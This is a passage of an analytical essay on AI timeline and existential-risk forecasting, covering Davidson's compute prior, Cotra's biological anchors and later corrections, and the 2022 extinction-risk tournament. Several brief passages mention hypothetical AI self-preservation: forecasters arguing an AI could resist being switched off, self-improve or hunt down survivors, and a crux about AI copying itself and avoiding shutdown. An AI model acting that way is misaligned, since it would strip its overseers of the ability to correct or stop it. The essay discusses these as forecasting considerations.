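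Higher spending explains most of the difference, but computation also got cheaper faster than Davidson assumed. Davidson's hundredfold fall in price over sixteen years means that a dollar buys about 33% more computation each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved 49% a year since 2023. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. If those rates held from Grok 4 onward, the largest training run would reach the 2036 level in Davidson's aggressive case around 2030.

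The forecasts' assumptions about training compute may not hold. In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. Larger runs may exist, because several developers publish so little that Epoch AI has to infer their compute from benchmark scores. But developers have also changed how they use their chips. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research compute, much of it for experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Total company spending has also kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

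Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but he used the largest single run because it was easier to measure and forecast, and because he wanted to explore the idea that bigger runs drive progress. That idea has less support now. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made.

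### Rerunning the prior

The calculation below uses these figures to estimate how much knowing about the surge would have changed the compute version of the prior. It follows Davidson's main method, which converts research effort into compute, and applies the same update formula as his yearly version.

The yearly version starts with 299 imaginary years of failure. A typical field grows by 4.3% a year, so each year contains about 4.2 successive 1% increases in total research. Davidson treats each of these as equal to five 1% increases in compute, which turns the 299 years into about 6,300 imaginary failed trials. He counts real failures from the amount of computation that $1 could buy in 1956. GPT-3 used nearly 18 orders of magnitude more, or about 4,090 increases of 1%, and none of them produced AGI.

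Getting from GPT-3 to the conservative case takes 772 more trials, and getting to the aggressive case takes 1,467. The chance that at least one succeeds is

772 / (6,325 + 4,087 + 772) = 6.9%

in the conservative case and 12% in the aggressive case, in line with Davidson's own results. Each tenfold increase in the record adds about 231 trials, which is worth only about two percentage points. The forecast responds so weakly because it depends on the logarithm of compute, and because 10,400 failures, most of them imaginary, already weigh against success.

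Even a forecaster who had foreseen Grok 4 exactly would therefore have raised the estimate only a little. Suppose they had also correctly guessed that a $100 billion run would follow by 2036, with chips improving by 49% a year from 2025. The record training run would then use about 8 × 10^30 FLOP, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 14%. With the $1 billion run that Davidson used in his final calculation, the chance is 8.8%, so the implied likelihood ratio is about 1.7.

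Grok 4 represents about 746 trials beyond GPT-3, almost as many as the conservative case allowed for the whole period to 2036. No system trained by the end of 2025 met Davidson's definition of AGI, so all 746 trials count as failures and lower the estimated probability that the next one succeeds.

| Largest run by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | The same chance after the failures to 2025 |
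|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP (conservative) | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP (central) | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP (aggressive) | 12% | 6.1% |
| 8 × 10^30 FLOP (foresight) | 14% | 8.0% |

The right-hand column is lower mostly because the industry has used up many of the trials included in the forecast. Their failure lowers the estimated chance of success per trial by only about 7%. Still, a person who relied on this method alone would give success by 2036 a lower probability after the largest increase in computing in the field's history than before it.

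Davidson's method of spreading probability evenly over the orders of magnitude up to evolution's total compute gives the opposite result. Training runs up to the size of Grok 4 have ruled out another 3.2 orders of magnitude, which raises the chance of AGI in each remaining one from 4.5% to 5.2%. A run of 8 × 10^30 FLOP by 2036 would now mean a 22% chance of AGI. Failures raise the chance per step if the goal probably lies before a fixed limit, but lower it if nobody knows whether the goal is reachable at all. Compute data can't show which case applies to AGI.

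Training Grok 4 also took about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP at which one of Davidson's biological hypotheses put the chance of AGI at 50%. One missed forecast at 50% odds is weak evidence against a method, but anyone who cites that hypothesis should now take the miss into account.

The compute version has a 30% weight in Davidson's central estimate, so foreseeing the surge would have raised his 8% by perhaps two to four percentage points. A reasonable change in the first-trial probability would have changed the estimate more.

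Davidson's forecast also depends on the exchange rate between research and compute, which he took from OpenAI's ImageNet result. More recent measurements, described below, put algorithmic progress at the frontier at about threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about 11 times in seven years instead of 5.5, so if the number of AI researchers still grows by 11% a year, one doubling of research is worth about ten doublings of compute. With an exchange rate of 10, Davidson gives 4.4% for the conservative case and 8.1% for the aggressive one. Faster algorithmic progress lowers his forecast because it means that less of AI's progress is attributed to compute, whereas in Cotra's model it makes AGI likely to arrive sooner.

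### Cotra's biological anchors

Davidson took his price and spending projections from Cotra's 2020 draft report on transformative AI. Cotra asked in what year a developer could first afford to train a single transformative model. Her forecast depends on how much training compute that would require and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

For the required amount she used the human brain, as the one known example of general intelligence. She did not know which comparison with the brain was right, so she gave weights to several, which she called anchors:

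- The lifetime anchor (5%) uses the computation in a brain from birth to adulthood. After adjustments, its median is about 10^28 FLOP.
- Three neural network anchors (65% together) assume a model that runs on about as much computation as the brain. They differ in how long a task the model must learn to plan for, from seconds to years.
- The genome anchor (10%) assumes a model with brain-like computation but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Its median is about 10^33 FLOP.
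- The evolution anchor (10%) is the total for animal evolution that Davidson borrowed, about 10^41 FLOP.

The last 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The anchors serve the same purpose as Davidson's reference classes and are also loose comparisons. But they refer to a physical quantity, so a forecaster can extend a trend in that quantity until it reaches them.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Cotra projected its growth from larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. She combined this projection with her estimate of the compute required to train transformative AI, which gave about an 8% chance that the required compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

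### The error in the growth rate

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the model six years later. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was sceptical of it at first. He now thinks most of its premises held up, including the importance of scale, but that its forecast date was about twenty years too late. To find the mistake, he used John Crox's 2025 check of the growth rates in Cotra's model and Davidson's later one against Epoch AI's data.

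| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two expected figures. Over five years, effective compute would have grown about 600-fold at the expected rate, but it grew about 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, but they left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Both forecasts underestimated progress in algorithms by much more than growth in compute. Measured growth in effective compute was three times the expected rate, with a factor of 2.3 coming from algorithms and 1.3 from compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three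 quarters of the shortfall. Epoch AI's newer estimate of fivefold growth in training compute would make the total shortfall larger and the share due to algorithms smaller.

Cotra forecast algorithmic progress by adjusting a base rate. Her main source was the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Such a model might also need separate advances in, for example, vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other, and expected many readers to change it.

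Both the base rate and the adjustment were too low. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard for systems of the day. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, with little room left for improvement, while the frontier still has plenty, so the ImageNet study was the wrong reference class. Even unadjusted, its rate of 1.7 was far below the measured 3.0, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the error on algorithms.

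Her reasons for the adjustment were sensible, and nothing in the study could have shown that they pointed in the wrong direction. The bigger fault was using a single number for something so uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made this criticism after the report appeared, arguing that the model was overconfident because it treated the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. His own version of the model, which benefited from two more years of data, assumed faster algorithmic progress, gave more weight to the smaller anchors, and had a median of 2036.

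### Crox's recalculation

Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, the date of AGI moved from 2040 to 2030. The model extends Cotra's by letting AI systems speed up AI research as they improve. Crox's measure of AGI is full economic automation, meaning AI that could do any task people are paid for, at a competitive cost and within a year of adaptation.

Crox made two changes. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, about half of the combined shift. He also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Because the model links the share of tasks that AI can do to effective compute, this assumption lowers the estimated requirement for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. This second change alone moved the date to 2032. Together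 the two changes gave late 2028, and after Crox allowed for scaling to slow down and ran several scenarios, the mean was 2030.

| Version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| With 2.5% of research tasks already automated | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |
| Crox's scenarios: aggressive, central, conservative | 2026, 2027–2028, 2035 |

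Crox called the first change uncontroversial and the second debatable. He considered a range of 1% to 10% plausible for the second, and admitted that it is hard to ground empirically. Evidence at the time included a test by the research organisation METR, in which the best systems did as well on research engineering tasks as people working for about four hours. That is useful evidence about engineering, but converting it to a percentage of all research tasks takes several steps of judgement.

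The recalculation therefore supports a narrower claim than Alexander's. Correcting the measured inputs moves the date a substantial amount, about five years earlier, but it is still well after 2030. The rest of the change comes from an estimate of how good the systems of 2024 were. Davidson's 2021 prior deliberately left out that kind of evidence, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about it.

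### The dispute over the retrospective

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the prominent critics of Cotra's report, objected that the compute used by brains is little help in estimating what an AI will need, because a new method can change the requirement completely. He also placed the report in the reference class of AI forecasts, citing a half-joking law, credited to Charles Platt, that every forecast puts powerful AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fit that pattern, with a median of 2050.

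Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 forecast Davidson had wanted to test, defended Cotra's report. He thought the record of past forecasts fitted Platt's law only loosely, and that "a few decades" had been a good answer for several decades. He also read the anchors as a soft upper limit on the date, because by the time anyone can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, someone may well have found a cheaper way. On this reading, the forecast is more likely to be too late than too early. But Cotra called her probabilities a rough central estimate, neither especially cautious nor especially bold, which limits this defence.

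Alexander defends Cotra's method, arguing that no new approach has overturned the trend in effective compute and that the oddest anchors barely affect the result. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the comparison with a brain that plans over hours to days gives nearly the same date. He credits another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, with noticing that the elaborate model depended on one or two poorly researched numbers. Alexander thinks it counts in favour of this kind of modelling that fixing the algorithmic progress estimate nearly corrects the forecast.

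One critic of the retrospective replied that a new approach had arrived. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models use more computation while answering a question. GPT-5 seems to have used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic saw this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, and argued that it altered the relationship Cotra relied on. The critic also rejected the argument that the extreme anchors cancel out, because if a method produces absurd figures at both ends, such as a total dominated by the nervous systems of microscopic worms, there is little reason to trust the figures in the middle. The critic added that forecasts should ultimately be judged by whether they were right, and thought that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong.

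Another reader defended Cotra on the first point, arguing that spending more computation on answers soon costs more than hiring a person. On this view, it gives a one-time gain worth perhaps two years of progress, while training compute can still grow by several orders of magnitude.

The critic is right that neither Cotra's nor Davidson's model had a place for this source of progress. Yudkowsky had also suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design alone would stall not far beyond GPT-3's level, and the lukewarm reception of Grok 4 gives that view a little support. But he had expected a new paradigm to make a brain-sized training run irrelevant, and the new approach did not do that. It also used models that scaling had produced. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky's broader argument was sound, because if deep learning looked set to take until the 2050s, people would probably find something faster first,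 so either way the date should have been earlier than Cotra's.

The claim that Cotra's date was wrong is also less certain than either side admits. Nobody has yet built the transformative model she was forecasting, so the evidence against 2050 is her mistaken growth rate and current opinion, which is partly a response to the same rapid progress. The measured error in her growth rate is enough to show that her 8% probability for 2030 was too low on her own assumptions. How much too low depends on the anchors, and no measurement since 2020 has shown which of them is right.

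## Technology-risk base rates in the 2022 extinction-risk tournament

Cotra and Davidson each built a forecast from a model with a few main inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, instead asked 169 people for their probabilities and offered them money for persuading one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Eighty participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

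Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that one aim of the tournament was to record people's starting beliefs about these risks. Policy debates assume the risks are big enough to matter, he said, but people rarely state the belief they are starting from.

In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers said the questions would cover the next three years, the next ten, and the next thirty or more. Over four stages, participants wrote forecasts with reasons and refined both in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts about dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted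 what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions.

### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

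| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's superforecasters who answered a later survey had a median forecast of 0.225% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the AI experts who answered it had a median of 2%. The medians of 1% and 6% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) are for extinction from any cause.

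Even the superforecasters must have expected the danger from AI to grow as it becomes more capable. If the yearly chance of AI causing extinction stayed at the level they gave for the years to 2030, it would add up to about 0.001% by 2100, but their median forecast for 2100 was nearly 400 times higher.

The tournament's superforecasters treated AI differently from other hazards. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe, while for nuclear war the proportion was about 2% (0.074% against 4%). In a review of the results on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

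### The base rate in the forecasters' reasons

It is unclear whether any event in recorded history meets the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. By Alexander's figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. If no such catastrophe has occurred in 5,000 years of recorded history, Laplace's rule gives a 1.5% chance of one by 2100. The median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 9% among superforecasters and 20% among domain experts. Moving from 1.5% to those forecasts requires likelihood ratios of about 6 and 16. A ratio of 6 isn't hard to defend, since nuclear weapons have existed for less than a fiftieth of those 5,000 years.

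For AI alone, the participants appealed to a base rate without calculating one. Hadshar quotes from many of the summaries that teams wrote of their discussions. One team reports that some members thought AI was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". None of the quoted summaries gives a number for that rate, so nobody can work out the likelihood ratio implied by the final forecasts.

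The summaries show that the sceptics were thinking of how people have survived almost everywhere. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people, twice the threshold for extinction, have no contact with the outside world. Another team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have as little reason to hunt down remote villagers as to exterminate raccoons.

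Teams also recalled that the field of AI had missed its forecast dates before, and one mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims about AGI. This precedent is close to Fodor's reference class of failed doomsday predictions, though it concerns claims about progress. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, adds that sceptics remembered the internet doing less for economic growth than its enthusiasts expected. They concluded that people who predict the biggest effects from a new technology are usually wrong.

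Recent AI progress was the main evidence that moved forecasters away from these precedents. One forecaster listed four AI systems from 2022, including the code-writing AlphaCode and the image generator Imagen, and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by then. Another team pointed out that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. A third cited an earlier forecasting contest in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one related to safety.

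Many of the other arguments were theoretical. Forecasters with higher estimates argued that an AI could improve itself repeatedly, resist being switched off, or design a weapon that nobody has thought of. Those with lower estimates expected governments to regulate AI, militaries to keep it away from nuclear weapons, and safety research to grow. One team remarked that people tend to underrate defence when there is no base rate. The two groups differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments, and so in how much these arguments could change their forecasts.

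### Pandemics and nuclear war

Natural plagues have a long historical record, and the experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on their risk. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses centuries of data to estimate a rate of about 25% a century for plagues of the size the tournament asked about, or 20% between 2022 and 2100. The experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%.

Both groups therefore lowered the historical rate, with implied likelihood ratios of about 0.35 for the experts and 0.17 for the superforecasters. Alexander finds both adjustments reasonable because medicine and epidemiology are better now than in most of the centuries the data cover. Both groups mostly extrapolated from past frequency to forecast how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, and they largely agreed about global warming.

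He concludes that the groups disagreed only about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they were closest on nuclear war, but it measured the gap in percentage points. According to a commenter on its announcement, the domain experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

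| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural plague | 8% | 4% | 2.1 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

In terms of odds, the groups differed almost as much on extinction by nuclear war as on extinction by AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how far to trust a clean historical record in general, and only part of it about AI.

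### Four months of argument

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreement and minimal convergence between experts and superforecasters, although the tournament's organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would combine into a shared estimate. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

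Some of the reasons are practical. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. He saw nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in the part of the tournament he could see. Many superforecasters suspected the recent advances in AI were hype, and he found no way to get them to look closely. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that colleagues wrote hasty notes and took more than a week to reply.

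The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

Karger and colleagues propose a psychological explanation for the lack of movement in forecasts. Participants may have been looking for confirmation of what they already believed, rather than weighing the evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, on questions so distant that they would never be embarrassed by a wrong answer. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

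Bayes' theorem explains some of the stalemate, however. If two people agree on the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, each multiplies their odds by the same number, so an eightfold gap between their odds remains. Arguments narrow the gap only when one side has evidence the other lacks, or when someone changes their mind about how strong the evidence is. According to McCluskey, few participants were learning much.

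The numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. When they surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording affected the tournament's participants much less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody had yet tested that. A forecaster without a calculated base rate is more exposed to such effects than one who starts from a calculated figure such as 20%.

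Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, offers some support for low estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters but not at predicting experts, and that superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

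After considering the tournament's results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.5 to 0.7. He would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account had not made the sceptics' reasons sound weak to him.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why tournament participants had not changed their forecasts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

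Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than in Ord's work as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the arguments they had heard led them to change their forecasts. At the end, the concerned group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics', a far wider gap than in the tournament, because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

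Lack of effort does not explain this result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Failure to agree is also common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

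The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would take a real demonstration more seriously than any theoretical argument, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of sceptical and concerned participants.

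Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The groups differed most on timing. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

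The two groups based those dates on different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the world usually changing slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached most continents. This comparison is the kind of outside view that Ord's 20% chance of losing control lacked, although here too the institute gives no rate. Large mammals did not build humans or have any say in their goals, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the comparison applies to AI.

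Readers of the study argued about who bears the burden of proof. One commenter noted that nobody has built AGI, no technology has been able to kill everyone, and no highly lethal technology has been cheap and easy to copy. Sceptics can point to that record, the commenter argued, but anyone predicting a break with it needs a theory, so the concerned group's long chains of reasoning might reflect their position more than their temperament. Another commenter agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. In this commenter's view, failing to persuade people chosen for good judgement should count heavily against such an argument.

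That reply is fair as a default, but it treats the sceptics' reluctance as independent evidence. They may have been applying the same rule of thumb about long arguments, and if so, their verdict adds little to the rule.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

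| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast for that had been 2035.

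Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts, and the product of the four is about 65. Multiplying them is valid only if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single row.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The sceptics' rule that new technologies disappoint their enthusiasts worked well for hydrogen but poorly for language models. Because the experts expected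 faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such formulas are hard to beat. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend formula.

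### Whether the misses should change the long-run estimates

One reason many superforecasters gave for their low estimates was that they suspected in 2022 that AI was overhyped. AI then outran their forecasts on all four measures, which counts against that reason. They also underestimated training costs. Alexander noted in 2023 that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $63 million to train, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% in the summer of 2023. Scaling the superforecasters' figure by the same factor would raise it from about 2% to 5%.

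However, most participants already expected AGI by 2100. Alexander thought the main disagreement was over whether it would kill people once it arrived, which results on a mathematics benchmark can't settle. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most did not want to change their forecasts. In its 2025 check, the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

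The first AI forecasts to fail were also bound to be mostly those that expected slow progress. A forecast that AI will reach some level in 2035 fails as soon as AI reaches it, while a forecast of 2027 can't be shown to be too early until 2027 has passed. This is a reason to discount the experts' lead, but it doesn't make a forecast that gave 2.3% to something that happened any more accurate.

The participants' answers help show how much the misses should matter. In the later survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume AGI by 2070, an implied likelihood ratio of 4.5. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. Medians from different questions need not be consistent in this way, but these suggest that many superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was unlikely.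 Faster progress should raise the probability of AGI by then.

It should not raise the estimate of extinction above about 1%, though, because the superforecasters gave that figure assuming AGI was certain by 2070. Even 1% may be too high for AI alone. The survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause, and 1% was also the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes.

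On these numbers, a superforecaster who accepts that AI is moving faster than expected should perhaps double or triple an estimate of 0.2%. To reach the AI experts' 3% or Ord's 10%, the forecaster would have to change their mind about what advanced AI would do. The benchmark results could contribute to that change only indirectly, by making the forecaster less confident that the world changes slowly.

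If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, with a likelihood ratio of 1.03. A question that closes in 2030 could be more informative. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

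## Revisions of AGI timelines after ChatGPT and GPT-4

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked some tournament participants about extinction again after GPT-4, most kept their earlier estimates. People who forecast the arrival of AGI changed theirs much more. Between 2020 and 2023, Cotra, Metaculus users and the AI researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys all moved their median dates earlier by 10 to 25 years. Many of these revisions came before both ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023.

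### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) appeared almost four months before ChatGPT. In 2020 Cotra had estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median arrival date of about 2050. The update raised the chance to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved the median to about 2040. Cotra also calculated her own likelihood ratios, which few forecasters do. They were 3.05 for arrival by 2036 and about 1.5 for arrival by 2050.

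She listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance:

1. She lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research.
2. Such a model might not need to learn long, complicated new skills efficiently, which she had expected to be expensive to train.
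3. She gave explicit weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough.
4. Her 2020 trends had ignored the way that profitable AI attracts more research money, and the way that AI might speed up research itself.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale.
6. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.
7. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

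Only the continued scaling and the benchmark scores were new evidence about AI systems, and she ranked both low. She had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work, so two more years of success raised her confidence only modestly. She was unsure how much weight to give the benchmarks. The tenfold error was in one of her model's inputs, and correcting it was equivalent to a little under two years of growth in effective compute at the 3.6-fold annual rate the model assumed.

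The rest came from rethinking the problem. She argued for the lower bar by reasoning that if the field would take ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. This argument is reasonable, but she could have made it in 2020. It also changes the target, so her 15% and 35% describe slightly different events. She said the ratio of 3.05 covered both observations and "logical updates", and most of it seems to come from logical updates.

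One reader disputed the most important reason, arguing that human labour may not be what holds AI research back, since even small experiments need a lot of computation. The reader also noted that the record scores on the two benchmarks with the biggest surprises came from combining fairly simple, mostly unoriginal techniques with massive compute. If that is typical, automating the researchers would speed up progress by much less than tenfold.

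Other readers asked about the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's model assumed that the compute needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, and they pointed to newer work that suggested a halving every year. Her seven reasons for the revision do not include a faster measured rate, so she moved the date in the right direction but left the estimate that most needed correcting largely unchanged.

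She also gave some evidence for longer timelines. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size. She had assumed slower growth, so the finding meant that a brain-sized model would need more data. A reader thought it odd that a more efficient way of training models should delay AGI. It does so only if the model has to be brain-sized, the assumption that critics of her method doubted most. She was also surprised that companies had not done more with language models. She had hoped for personal assistants that write emails, and for coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. She took their absence as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed, or harder to turn into products.

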